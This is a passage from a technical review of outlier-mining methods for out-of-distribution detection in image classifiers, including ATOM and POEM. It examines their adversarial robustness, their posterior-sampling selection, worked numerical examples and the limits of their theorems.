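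The difference could also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once, with fixed random seeds, and a difference of 0.2 points between two single runs means very little. Even larger differences need some caution, because later researchers found that repeated ATOM training can produce very different levels of robustness.

### Where ATOM's own tests find weaknesses

ATOM's error varies widely between test sets, which its averages don't show. Under the bounded attack on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 0.38% for LSUN-crop but 52.76% for LSUN-resize, which starts from the same photographs, and 52.48% for iSUN. LSUN-resize and iSUN account for about 85% of the total error across all six test sets. FPR95 was below 1% on clean images from either set, so the results without an attack did not reveal this weakness.

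Chen and colleagues also repeated the bounded attack with 100 steps and five random restarts, keeping the most damaging result. ATOM's FPR95 rose from 20.55% to 26.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.72% to 45.11% on CIFAR-100. ATOM still did much better than the best competing method, but the increase shows that the 40-step attack had missed some harmful perturbations, and the 100-step attack may have missed others.

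ATOM never trained on corrupted images, yet on CIFAR-10 it lowered FPR95 under corruption from outlier exposure's 56.25% to 25.26%. On CIFAR-100, it failed almost completely, accepting 93.15% of OOD images under corruption alone and 93.44% under the combined attack, so the bounded perturbation added almost nothing. Training with perturbations of up to 8/255 evidently gives little protection against heavy blur or noise when there are many ID classes and the detector is already weak.

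FPR95 under the combined attack depends heavily on the auxiliary pool. Replacing TinyImages with ImageNet-RC lowered it to 58.49% on CIFAR-100 and 18.35% on CIFAR-10.

The better pool, ImageNet-RC, also reduced ATOM's lead over ACET, a 2019 method by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf that perturbs random outliers and trains the classifier to be unconfident on them. With TinyImages, ACET's FPR95 under the bounded attack on CIFAR-10 was 74.45%, about 54 points worse than ATOM's. With ImageNet-RC, ACET's was 17.10% and ATOM's was 7.46%. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrank from about 38 points to 8. The two methods use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mining, but it suggests that a good pool can provide much of the robustness that ATOM gets from selection.

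### What later attacks found

A failed attack does not prove that a detector is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) showed in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that this was a problem for ATOM. Training against perturbed outliers makes the detector's score nearly flat around them. The gradient can then be exactly zero, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow even if a harmful perturbation exists nearby.

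They therefore combined several attacks. One ran for 500 steps with five restarts, and another began from varied starting points, including a copy of the image with reduced contrast. A third, Square Attack, used no gradients and up to 5,000 queries to the model. They found the published ATOM models much less robust than Chen and colleagues had reported. They then retrained ATOM with its original code, a different pool (OpenImages) and a perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of 8/255. The retrained models did better than the published ones, but training was inconsistent and sometimes produced almost no robustness.

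Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ATOM with a 100-step attack on eight OOD datasets. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) retrained ATOM with a different network and outlier pool, then attacked it for 40 steps. The table gives ATOM's AUROC when the attacker perturbs only OOD inputs, averaged over each paper's test sets. Chen and colleagues' figures are for their stronger attack.

| Evaluation | Budget | CIFAR-10: AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100: AUROC (%) |
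|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 8/255 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Meinke and colleagues | 0.01 | 34.8 | 68.4 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.7 | 72.8 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 8/255 | 64.6 | – |

All the later figures are lower, and two of the three for CIFAR-10 are worse than random guessing. Differences in pools, networks and test sets explain some of this, but not the weakness of the published models, which Meinke and colleagues attacked directly. An easy test set of smooth noise also raises the average AUROC to 34.8%. On the three sets of real images, AUROC was between 20% and 24%.

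ATOM held up better on CIFAR-100. In tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, it scored 72.8%, only about a point below their own defence, ATD, which scored 73.9%. But in the evaluation by Meinke and colleagues, the robust CIFAR-100 model had much lower classification accuracy than a model trained with ordinary outlier exposure.

Meinke and colleagues' alternative, ProoD, adds a small second network that separates ID data from outliers. They can mathematically bound this network's output for every perturbation within the budget, so their evidence of robustness doesn't rely on attacks. On three of four CIFAR-10 test sets, the AUROC guaranteed by this bound was higher than the AUROC ATOM achieved against their attacks.

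### Attacks on in-distribution inputs

An attacker can also perturb an ID image so that the detector rejects it. A self-driving car might then treat a real road sign as unfamiliar. ATOM is trained to reject perturbed outliers but not to accept perturbed ID images, and it has almost no defence against this attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured its AUROC on CIFAR-10 as 15.6% when ID inputs were attacked and 6.7% when both ID and OOD inputs were attacked. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found AUROCs between 3.3% and 25.7% across six OOD test sets for attacks on ID inputs, and at most 2.4% for attacks on both.

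In a two-dimensional toy problem, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained one network against perturbed outliers and another against perturbed ID points. Each became robust only to the attack it had trained against. Their method, HALO, trains on both. Averaged over their six test sets, its AUROC under attacks on OOD inputs was 79.6%, compared with ATOM's 64.6%. But HALO's protection against both attacks came with a lower AUROC on clean inputs, 91.1% compared with ATOM's 96.7%.

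Whether this counts as a failure of ATOM depends on the application. Chen and colleagues aimed to defend only against altered OOD inputs, and Meinke and colleagues deliberately limit ProoD in the same way. They argue that some altered ID images are odd enough to reject, and that robustness on ID data is known to reduce accuracy. This limit is reasonable where a false rejection only sends an image to a human reviewer, but much less reasonable where an attacker could shut down a service by causing thousands of false rejections.

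### Recent comparisons

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports that ATOM's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rises from 23.57% on clean inputs to 66.14% under projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 72.81% to 79.35%. The paper's own method, which needs no outlier pool, has an average FPR95 of 27.68% on CIFAR-10 across clean inputs and five kinds of attack, compared with 56.13% for ATOM.

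These numbers are weak evidence about mining, because ATOM's outlier pool was Food-101, a collection of food photographs. With TinyImages, ATOM's clean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 1.69%, so the detector in this comparison was already poor before any attack. The attacks may also have been weak. Li and colleagues describe attacking both ID and OOD data, yet ATOM kept an AUROC of 72.56% on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent, whereas the two evaluations that attacked the rejection score found AUROCs near zero. A likely explanation is that the general-purpose attack software Li and colleagues used targeted the predicted class instead.

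Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, report that leading detectors are still highly susceptible to attack. They object to ATOM mainly on practical grounds, because adversarial training takes a lot of compute and cannot protect a model that is already trained. Their method, ROSS, leaves the network unchanged. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, scores each copy, and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. ID inputs tend to have more stable scores than OOD inputs, so ROSS adds a bonus for stability, but only when the median is already high enough to suggest ID data.

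Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS against attacks in both directions and found gains of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods. They attribute its resistance partly to its computing the score without gradients. The experience with ATOM calls for caution here, because an attack that cannot find a useful gradient may fail even when a harmful perturbation exists.

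## How does POEM choose outliers by posterior sampling?

POEM (posterior sampling-based outlier mining), by Ming and colleagues, changes NTOM's selection rule in two ways. It prioritizes outliers whose classification is uncertain over those misclassified with high confidence. It also measures that uncertainty with a model drawn at random from a range of plausible ones, whereas NTOM uses a single best estimate.

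### Exploration and exploitation

The random draw comes from research on repeated decisions under uncertainty. In the standard problem, the multi-armed bandit, a gambler faces a slot machine with several arms whose payout rates are unknown. Pulling the arm that has paid best so far is called exploitation, and pulling another arm to learn more about it is called exploration. The gambler has to balance the two, because only exploiting may never reveal the best arm and only exploring wastes pulls on arms already known to be bad.

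*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. The gambler has pulled arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, winning 600 times on arm 1 and 400 times on arm 2, and has pulled arm 3 only five times, winning twice. A greedy gambler keeps pulling arm 1, because its estimated rate of 0.6 is the highest and further pulls will hardly change it. But five pulls are weak evidence, and arm 3 could easily have a rate above 0.6.

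William Thompson proposed posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, in 1933 for medical trials. The gambler keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate, draws one rate from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The gambler then uses the payout to update that arm's distribution. In the example, this method selects arm 1 with probability 0.82, arm 3 with probability 0.18 and arm 2 almost never. These are also the probabilities that each arm is the best, given the results so far.

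People often describe posterior sampling informally as balancing exploration and exploitation. According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), existing theory does not make clear what trade-off the method makes or what it optimizes.

Ming and colleagues treat outlier mining as a problem of this kind. The action is to choose outliers from the pool, and the reward for choosing x is its boundary score:

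G(x) = −|f(x)|

Here f(x) is the true outlier logit, the log-odds that x is an outlier. The reward is highest, at zero, when the probability that x is an outlier is exactly 0.5. It falls to −3 when the logit is 3 or −3, so an example confidently classified as an outlier gets the same low reward as one confidently classified as in-distribution. NTOM is the greedy strategy, because it uses its current estimate without accounting for how uncertain that estimate is.

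### The training loop

POEM's network has two branches that share one set of features, φ(x), the activations of the last hidden layer. The classification branch has the usual K outputs. The mining branch is a single linear layer with a weight vector w, and it estimates the outlier logit as w·φ(x). Each epoch runs as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 candidates at random from the auxiliary pool.
2. Score each candidate by −|w·φ(x)|, using the current draw of w.
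3. Select the 50,000 candidates with the highest scores.
4. Train the network for one epoch on these outliers and the 50,000 ID images, with the classification loss plus 0.1 times the energy loss.
5. Add the new features to a queue that holds the 200,000 most recent ones.
6. Recompute the posterior distribution of w from the queue and draw a new w for the next epoch.

The first w comes from a prior distribution centred on zero, so the first selection is arbitrary, much as it is for NTOM.

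Step 4 trains the network on the classification and energy losses, but it doesn't train w. The mining branch is used only to select outliers for training, and the deployed detector uses a threshold on the energy instead. POEM therefore selects outliers near the mining branch's boundary to improve the energy detector's boundary. The two boundaries should be roughly similar, because both models share features and separate ID data from outliers, but the method doesn't guarantee this. For example, an image with w·φ(x) near zero may already have an energy above the outlier margin, in which case the energy loss gives it no gradient.

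POEM also uses one draw of w for a whole epoch, so a 100-epoch run uses about 100 draws, and all 50,000 outliers in an epoch come from around the same sampled boundary. Redrawing w moves that boundary between epochs but doesn't spread the selection over different kinds of image within an epoch. *DOS* divided TI-300K into six clusters by meaning and found that greedy selection selected from them very unevenly. Like greedy selection, POEM ranks images by a single number, so it has no safeguard against the same imbalance.

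### Computing the posterior

A full posterior over all the weights of a deep network requires far too much computation. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared approximations to it on bandit problems. Many methods that did well in supervised learning did worse when used to guide decisions. One simple method was robust and easy to tune. It trains the network normally, then does exact Bayesian linear regression on the last hidden layer, treated as fixed features. POEM uses this method for its mining branch.

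The regression assumes that each example has a target y equal to w·φ(x) plus random noise with variance σ². Before seeing any data, w has a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the queued features, and let **y** be the vector of their targets. The posterior is then also normal, with

precision: P = ΦΦᵀ/σ² + Σ⁻¹

covariance: C = P⁻¹

mean: μ = CΦ**y**/σ²

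Ming and colleagues call P the posterior covariance matrix, but it is the inverse of the covariance, usually called the precision. Only the name is wrong, because their sampling formula uses P⁻¹ as the covariance. Riquelme and colleagues' formula has the inverse in the right place.

Every outlier gets the target +3 and every ID image gets −3, which are about the log-odds of 0.95 and 0.05. Probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 would have infinite log-odds, which a regression cannot fit.

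POEM differs from the method of Riquelme and colleagues, on which it is based, in two ways that affect the draws. First, Riquelme and colleagues recomputed every stored feature after updating the network, though they warned that this could take too much computation in practice. POEM's queue holds features from the previous four epochs, so most of them come from older versions of the network, while the candidates' features come from the newest. The mismatch is probably small late in training, when the network changes slowly. Second, Riquelme and colleagues estimated the noise variance from the data, whereas POEM fixes it in advance. Ming and colleagues don't report the values of σ² and Σ, even though these determine how much the draws vary around the mean.

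### A worked example

Suppose the features have two dimensions, the noise variance is 1 and the prior covariance is the identity matrix. The queue contains one ID image with features (1, 0) and one outlier with features (0, 1).

Here ΦΦᵀ is the identity, so the precision is twice the identity and the covariance is half the identity. Φ**y** is (−3, 3), so the posterior mean is (−1.5, 1.5). With these weights, the ID image has a logit of −1.5 and the outlier has a logit of 1.5. Each logit is halfway between the prior mean of zero and its target.

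Only one of three candidates can be chosen. The table gives each candidate's estimated logit, once with the posterior mean of w and once with a random draw of w.

| Candidate | Features | Logit with the mean, w = (−1.5, 1.5) | Logit with a draw, w = (−1.1, 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| B | (0.2, 2) | 2.70 | 3.58 |
| C | (2, 1.5) | −0.75 | 0.65 |

With the mean weights, POEM would select A, whose logit is exactly zero. With the drawn weights, it selects C, because 0.65 is closer to zero than 0.80. This draw is not unusual, since both weights are 0.4 from the mean and each has a standard deviation of 0.71. Over many draws, POEM would select A about 66% of the time, C 22% and B 12%.

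If POEM trains on C, the features (2, 1.5) enter the queue with a target of +3. Ignoring any change in the network, the posterior mean moves to (−0.59, 2.18). C's logit rises from −0.75 to 2.09. A's logit rises from 0 to 1.59, even though POEM didn't select A, because its features are similar to C's. The ID image's logit also rises, from −1.5 to −0.59. The boundary has moved towards the ID data, so a candidate now has to resemble the ID image more closely to be near the boundary.

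The draws above vary far more than they would in practice because the queue holds only two examples. Averaged over the examples in the queue, the variance of the estimated logit is at most the noise variance σ² times the number of weights, divided by the number of examples. With σ² = 1, 400 weights and 200,000 examples, this bound is 0.002, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.045. The targets for ID images and outliers are 6 apart, so for images like those in the queue, a draw will rank candidates almost exactly as the mean does. Sampling adds noticeable exploration only if the noise variance is large or the candidates' features differ from everything in the queue.

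### Undecided outliers and confident mistakes

POEM's preference for outliers with rejection probabilities near 0.5 changes the selection even when the draw equals the mean. In the CIFAR-10 example, the school bus and the real truck each have a rejection probability of 0.02, and the blurred farm machinery has one of 0.5. Their logits are about −3.9, −3.9 and 0. NTOM with a skip fraction of zero ranks the school bus and the truck first. POEM ranks the farm machinery first and gives the other two the same low score as an outlier that the model rejects with a probability of 0.98.

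This protects the detector from false outliers that the model confidently and correctly accepts, such as the truck. NTOM needs the skip fraction q to do this, but POEM uses the logit and needs no such setting. POEM doesn't protect against a false outlier that falls near the boundary, such as a truck photographed from an odd angle.

The drawback is that POEM also does not select the school bus, the detector's worst error of the three. It can correct this error only indirectly. Training on undecided outliers moves the boundary towards the ID data, as in the worked example, and if the school bus shares features with those outliers, its logit will rise until it becomes a candidate. A mistake that resembles none of the undecided outliers may never become one.

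The selections made by NTOM and POEM should differ most when the model still makes many confident mistakes, or when the pool contains many false outliers that the model keeps accepting as in-distribution. Suppose both rules use the same logits and each selects 50,000 of 400,000 candidates. If 2,000 candidates have logits below −1 and another 48,000 lie between −1 and 1, both rules select all of the 48,000 and can differ in at most 2,000 selections. If 40,000 candidates have logits below −1, NTOM selects all 40,000, while POEM first selects the candidates with logits closest to zero.

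### Reported results

Ming and colleagues trained the same DenseNet with each method, using ImageNet-RC as the pool, and averaged the results over five runs. Each figure in the table is a mean over the six usual test sets.

| Selection rule | Outlier loss | CIFAR-10: FPR95 / AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Energy | 4.62 / 98.93 | 19.25 / 96.68 |
| NTOM (q = 0) | Rejection class | 4.38 / 99.08 | 19.96 / 96.29 |
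| POEM | Rejection class | 2.81 / 99.28 | 17.11 / 96.87 |
| POEM | Energy | 2.54 / 99.40 | 15.14 / 97.79 |

Ming and colleagues report in their abstract that POEM lowers FPR95 by 42.0% and 24.2% relative to greedy mining. That figure compares the last row with NTOM, which differs in both selection rule and loss. The third row keeps NTOM's loss and changes only the selection rule. On CIFAR-100, this change lowers FPR95 by 2.85 points, and switching to the energy loss lowers it by another 1.97, so selection accounts for about three fifths of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, selection accounts for 1.57 of the 1.84 points.

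The first and last rows both use the energy loss, so comparing them is another test of selection. POEM's FPR95 is 2.1 points lower than with random outliers on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points lower on CIFAR-100. The standard deviation across POEM's five runs was 0.56 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.16 on CIFAR-100, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. NTOM, by contrast, was no better on CIFAR-100 than random outliers with the energy loss.

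It is less clear that *posterior sampling* produced these gains. In the test with NTOM's loss, Ming and colleagues took the outlier logit from the classifier's output for class K+1. If they used that output directly in place of the mining branch, the third row involves no posterior draw, and its improvement over NTOM comes from a different way of ranking candidates by a single estimate. That ranking would also have been rough, because the softmax compares the outlier logit with the other logits, so a value of zero doesn't generally mean a probability of 0.5. If the exponentials of the other logits sum to 148, for example, an outlier logit of zero gives a probability of only 0.7%.

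The comparison with NTOM also depends on q. Ming and colleagues report results for q = 0 and q = 0.125. With 50,000 outliers selected from 400,000 candidates, q = 0.125 skips exactly the outliers that q = 0 would select. Moving from q = 0 to q = 0.125 raised NTOM's FPR95 from 4.38% to 7.21% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.96% to 23.06% on CIFAR-100. The hardest candidates were evidently useful here, which fits Chen and colleagues' expectation that ImageNet-RC contains few false outliers. Ming and colleagues present POEM's lack of q as an advantage, and these results support them. But POEM has a noise variance and a prior to set, and they don't report how much these affect its results.

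POEM still did better than the other methods when the auxiliary pool was changed to TinyImages. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 1.56%, compared with 3.27% for NTOM and 3.38% for random outliers with the energy loss.

Halving the pool from 400,000 to 200,000 candidates raised POEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 2.54% to 4.23%, which removed most of its advantage over NTOM's greedy mining (4.38% with the full pool). Ming and colleagues describe POEM as insensitive to pool size because its AUROC fell only from 99.40% to 99.29%. FPR95 probably rose because the 50,000 selected outliers made up a quarter of the smaller pool rather than an eighth, so the selection had to include easier ones.

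The averages obscure poor performance on one test set, LSUN-crop. In the separate results Ming and colleagues give for their released models, the CIFAR-100 model wrongly accepts 49.85% of LSUN-crop images and none of the LSUN-resize images. For the CIFAR-10 model, the figures are 13.36% and zero, and LSUN-crop contributes 87% of the total error across the six test sets. Both LSUN sets start from the same photographs, so the difference must come from how the images were cropped or shrunk. The training outliers come from a downsampled ImageNet, so the detector may have learned to recognise traces of resizing.

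The released CIFAR-100 model has an average FPR95 of 12.06%, which is 2.7 standard deviations better than the reported mean of 15.14%. No value in a set of five can be more than two standard deviations from the set's mean, so this model presumably comes from a separate run. Using it to represent POEM will overstate the method's typical performance.

### Is outlier mining really a bandit problem?

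In a bandit problem, the gambler learns about an arm only by pulling it, and raises or lowers their estimate of that arm depending on the payout. Russo and colleagues base their whole account of exploration on this feedback.

POEM gets no feedback on how good its choices are, because the reward G(x) depends on the true outlier logit, which nobody observes. The regression instead uses a fixed target of +3 for every selected outlier, whether or not it was a well-chosen borderline case. Ming and colleagues write the reward for an outlier as |3 + v|, where v is random noise. (With the minus sign from their definition, it would be −|3 + v|.) Apart from the noise, the reward is therefore constant, so the update contains no information about which choices were good.

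The constant is also an odd choice, because POEM selects an outlier for being near the boundary and then records it with a logit of 3, which would place it well away from the boundary. In the worked example, selecting C raised its estimated logit to 2.09 and made POEM less likely to choose similar outliers again, whereas a gambler returns to an arm that has paid well.

POEM also doesn't have to select an outlier to determine its target. The target is +3 for everything in the pool, and step 2 of the loop has already computed the features of all 400,000 candidates. All of them could go into the regression, though the calculation would be larger. A bandit player explores because pulling an arm is the only way to get information about it, and that reason doesn't apply to POEM.

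Ming and colleagues answer part of this objection in an appendix. They write that the true probability that an image is an outlier is not easy to obtain, so they use a target probability of 0.95 with noise. The loop only needs to find candidates with high *estimated* boundary scores. They argue that newly selected outliers always lie "in the middle", between the ID data and the outliers already in the training set. Adding them moves the estimated boundary closer to the ID data, the next selection lies closer still, and the estimate gradually approaches the true boundary. In their conference slides, they present the targets as approximate values of the unknown logit.

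This is a reasonable account of why the loop can work. Regression on targets of ±3 produces an ordinary linear classifier, whose output is near zero where ID data and outliers are hard to separate. In the worked example, the boundary tightens as described. But "always" is too strong, because each epoch uses a new random set of candidates and a changed network, so a later selection can lie further from the ID data than an earlier one. With hundreds of features, an image can also be close to the boundary without lying between the ID data and the outliers, because the boundary extends far beyond the region where the ID data lie.

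The reply is also an argument for a form of hard negative mining that concentrates on undecided cases, not for posterior sampling. Such mining needs neither a reward nor a random draw, and every step of the reply would still hold if POEM scored candidates with the posterior mean.

Ming and colleagues chose Thompson sampling partly because, with Bayesian linear regression, it has proven guarantees on how much reward a player loses while learning. Those guarantees don't cover POEM, because they assume that the player observes rewards from a fixed environment, while in POEM the rewards are unobserved and the features change every epoch. The paper's theorem is about the benefit of training on outliers with high boundary scores, regardless of how they are found.

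Random draws could still help by varying the selection from epoch to epoch. They may also keep the loop from settling on a poor boundary early on, when features are changing quickly and the estimate is unreliable. However, Russo and colleagues warn that Thompson sampling is a poor fit for problems that need little active exploration, where greedier methods usually do better. Outlier mining may be such a problem, since each epoch's random candidates already include new images.

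Replacing the draw in step 6 with the posterior mean would directly test whether posterior sampling helps. This changes one line of the algorithm and leaves the rest alone, including the preference for undecided outliers. Ming and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their results support selecting outliers near the estimated boundary much better than they support selecting them by posterior sampling.

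## What do the theoretical arguments prove?

Chen et al. and Ming et al. each support their method with a theorem about a simple detector on Gaussian data. Chen et al. prove that suitable outliers can replace some of the in-distribution data. Ming et al. prove an error bound that improves as the outliers get closer to the boundary. Neither theorem compares mined outliers with an equal number of random ones, and in the model Ming et al. use for their method, POEM, random outliers are better.

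### ATOM's model

The ID data in this model follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with mean μ and the same standard deviation in every direction. If that standard deviation is the unit of length, nearly all ID points lie about √d from μ, because the squared deviations in the d directions average about 1 and so add up to about d. The detector accepts every input inside a ball with centre u and radius r.

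OOD inputs may come from any distribution that puts at most a small share of them within a distance τ of μ, where

τ = √d + γ + ε√d

Here γ is the margin between ID and OOD data, and ε is the most an attacker can change each coordinate, which moves a point by at most ε√d overall. A detector that accepts points inside a ball of radius √d + γ around μ therefore works well. It wrongly rejects at most exp(−cγ²) of ID data, for some constant c, and wrongly accepts at most the small share of OOD inputs that can fall within τ under the model. These bounds hold no matter how little the OOD inputs resemble the auxiliary pool, which no benchmark can establish.

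The difficulty is estimating the centre, μ. The mean of n ID examples is off by about √(d/n). If an OOD input lies just outside the margin in the direction of this error, it is closer to the estimated centre than to μ by the full size of the error. The error must therefore be at most about γ, which requires on the order of d/γ² ID examples.

Outliers can help. Suppose that all of them lie on a spherical shell around μ, with a radius R larger than √d. None is closer to μ than R, but any other centre is closer than R to part of the shell. The learning rule searches within a distance s of the ID sample mean for the centre p that minimizes

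L(p) = share of outliers that a perturbation can bring within t of p

with t slightly below R. L(μ) is zero, and with enough outliers every badly wrong centre has a positive loss. The ID data then only have to narrow down the search.

A realistic pool is less tidy, so Chen and colleagues model it as a mixture:

pool = ν · shell + (1 − 2ν) · far outliers + ν · ID data

The share ν is small, and the far outliers come from a very wide Gaussian around the origin. They are not within t of any candidate centre, so they add nothing to any loss. The ID data in the pool are false outliers that lie within t of the true centre μ and add to its loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rule cannot distinguish good centres from bad ones when applied to the whole pool.

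Their remedy is to keep only outliers whose distance from the sample mean falls in an interval [a, b] around R. This excludes the ID data, which are closer, and the far outliers, so almost only the shell remains. If NTOM's scores followed distance in this model, setting its skip fraction to ν and selecting only the next νN candidates would have the same effect.

For example, let d be 10,000, R be 150 and ν be 1%, with the shell outliers evenly spread and no perturbations. The ID data lie about 100 from μ. All the ID data in the pool are within t of both μ and a wrong centre 5 units from it, and about 4.8% of the shell is within t of the wrong centre. On the whole pool, the loss is 1.000% for μ and 1.048% for the wrong centre. After selection, the loss is zero for μ and 4.8% for the wrong centre.

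The claim that the rule cannot work on the whole pool is therefore too strong, and Chen and colleagues don't prove it. The false outliers add the same amount to both losses, so an exact search over a fixed pool finds the same centre with or without selection. Selection matters when the losses are estimates. With a fresh sample of 100,000 pool items for each centre, the sampling error in each whole-pool loss is about 0.03 percentage points, not much smaller than the gap of 0.048. After selection, about 1,000 shell outliers remain and the gap is obvious. Neural networks train on small random batches, so this is a reasonable argument for mining, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

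### The price of Proposition 1

Proposition 1 states that mining lowers the ID data needed from order d/γ² to order d/γ⁴. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its two conditions are

ID examples: n ≥ C·d/γ⁴

pool items: n′ ≥ exp(Cγ⁴)/(ν²η²)

where C is an unspecified large constant and η measures how evenly the outliers cover the shell (1 is perfectly even). Chen and colleagues illustrate the saving with γ of order d^(1/8), which lowers the ID requirement from order d^(3/4) to order √d. With d = 10,000 and constants ignored, that is 100 ID examples instead of 1,000. They don't mention what this choice does to the other condition. Since γ⁴ is then √d, the pool has to grow as exp(C√d).

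The exponential comes from the geometry of the example. With 100 ID examples, the sample mean misses μ by about 10. The search must extend 10 units from the sample mean to reach μ, so it also includes centres 20 units from μ. These are hard to reject because, in high dimensions, centres further from μ are close to fewer outliers. As a centre moves away from μ, it gets closer to a shrinking cap of the shell and further from the rest. About 4.8% of the shell counts against a centre 5 units away, 0.04% against one 10 units away, and one outlier in roughly 80 billion against one 20 units away. Using 900 fewer ID examples would therefore require tens of billions of shell outliers, drawn from a pool a hundred times larger.

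The pool can be much smaller if the outliers cover the shell perfectly evenly, because the detector can then use the average of the selected outliers as its centre. A pool of order d/(ν²γ²) is enough, which is about 10 million items in the example, again ignoring constants. Mining is essential to this version because the average of the whole pool is 2νμ, which is close to the origin.

The outliers are useful here only because they are centred on μ. The method needs on the order of d/γ² shell outliers, the same as the number of ID examples it would need without any outliers, so each outlier is roughly as useful as one ID example. A real pool is unlikely to surround the ID data so evenly. If the outliers included more near-misses for trucks than for cats, their average would shift towards the trucks.

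Proposition 1 also shows only that suitable values of a, b, s and t exist. The proof sets the selection interval to R ± s, which requires knowing the shell's radius R, and t must lie just below R. In the example, t must be between 149.998 and 150. A histogram of distances might reveal R in this model, but the proposition includes no procedure for finding it.

The proof also covers only very small attacks. It requires γ² to be at least C·ε·R·√d, which limits ε in the example to about 0.0007 standard deviations even with C = 1. ATOM's experiments allow changes of 8/255, which is about an eighth of a standard deviation if colour values have a standard deviation of a quarter of their range. The proof therefore doesn't explain ATOM's robustness in those experiments.

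### POEM's theorem

Ming and colleagues place the ID data in one Gaussian with mean μ and the outliers in another with mean −μ. Both have the same standard deviation in every direction, which again serves as the unit of length. The detector accepts x if θ·x is positive, where θ is half the difference between the two sample means:

θ = ½ · (mean of n ID examples − mean of n outliers)

The two error rates, for ID data and for new inputs from the outlier distribution, are equal. Each is Q(z), the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

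z = μ·θ / ‖θ‖

so a larger z means fewer errors. The ideal θ points along μ, which gives z = ‖μ‖.

In this model, the outlier logit of x is −2μ·x, and the true boundary is the plane where μ·x = 0. Theorem 6.1 assumes that the selected outliers have an average absolute logit of at most h, so a smaller h means outliers closer to the boundary. With high probability,

z ≥ [ ‖μ‖² − ‖μ‖^(3/2) − h/2 ] / [ 2·√( (d + 1)/n + ‖μ‖² ) ]

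The right-hand side grows as h shrinks, and Ming and colleagues take this to show that mining near the boundary helps. The effect is small, and the bound is loose. With ‖μ‖ = 3, d = n and n large, lowering h from 1 to 0 reduces the guaranteed error rate from 30.1% to 27.4%.

The theorem doesn't apply to random outliers, because its proof requires h to be at most 1 and random outliers in this example have an average absolute logit of about 18. Setting h to 18 would make the bound on z negative, which guarantees nothing. This results from the proof technique, which uses only the size of μ·x and takes the worst possible sign. An outlier far out on the correct side therefore weakens the bound as much as one equally far out on the wrong side, even though it improves θ.

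### Mined and random outliers in the same model

With random outliers, the expected value of θ is ½(μ + μ) = μ. Outliers exactly on the boundary have no component along μ, so the expected value falls to μ/2. The noise perpendicular to μ has a squared length of about d/(2n) in both cases, so selecting boundary outliers halves the signal without changing this noise.

With ‖μ‖ = 3 and d = n, the results are as follows.

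| Outliers used | θ along μ | θ sideways | z | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n random outliers | 3.0 | 0.71 | 2.92 | 0.18% |
| n outliers on the boundary | 1.5 | 0.71 | 2.71 | 0.33% |
| 650n random outliers | 3.0 | 0.50 | 2.96 | 0.15% |

The last row accounts for the number of outliers examined in the search. Only about one outlier in 650 has a logit between −1 and 1, so finding n of them means examining about 650n. Training on all 650n instead would bring the error rate close to the minimum of 0.13%.

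This doesn't show that mining is bad for neural networks, because a difference of means weights easy outliers very differently than gradient descent does. In a difference of means, an outlier's influence on θ grows with its distance from the boundary, so the estimate avoids the saturation that mining is supposed to fix.

The result also depends on the shape of the pool. When the ID data and the outliers are Gaussians of the same shape, the direction between their means is the best one, so distant outliers are as informative as near ones. Mining does better than random selection if half the pool instead lies much further away, around −5μ, and 30 units off to one side. These outliers shift the sample mean sideways, which raises the error rate with random outliers (still measured between ID data and the near group) to about 3%. The error rate with boundary outliers stays at 0.33% because they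 come only from the near group.

To support mining, a theorem would have to hold the training method and the number of outliers fixed, then show that selected outliers give a lower error than random ones from the same pool. It would have to assume that a partly trained model selects the outliers, since the true boundary has yet to be learned. It should also cover OOD inputs that differ from the pool. Ming and colleagues consider such inputs in an appendix, with means shifted by up to a quarter of the length of μ, but they argue only informally that similar results should hold.

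### Newer theory on selecting examples

The closest result so far concerns ordinary classification. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) studies a linear classifier trained by least squares on M Gaussian examples in d dimensions, whose labels follow a true boundary exactly. When examples are plentiful, training on all of them gives an error of order √(d/M). Keeping only about 2d examples from a thin band near the boundary lowers the error to order d/M.

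With d = 40 and M = 4,000, Dohmatob's formulas give an error of about 2.4% for all the data, 0.23% for the best 80 examples, and 21% for 80 random examples. In this setting, a few hard examples therefore beat both the full set and a random subset of the same size.

The best band excludes the boundary itself. Choosing the 80 examples closest to the boundary gives a slightly higher error, 0.27%, because the classifier is fitted by least squares. The target outputs are exactly 1 and −1, so least squares penalizes an easy example for being too far on the correct side. If all the examples are about equally far from the boundary, a linear function can fit their labels almost perfectly.

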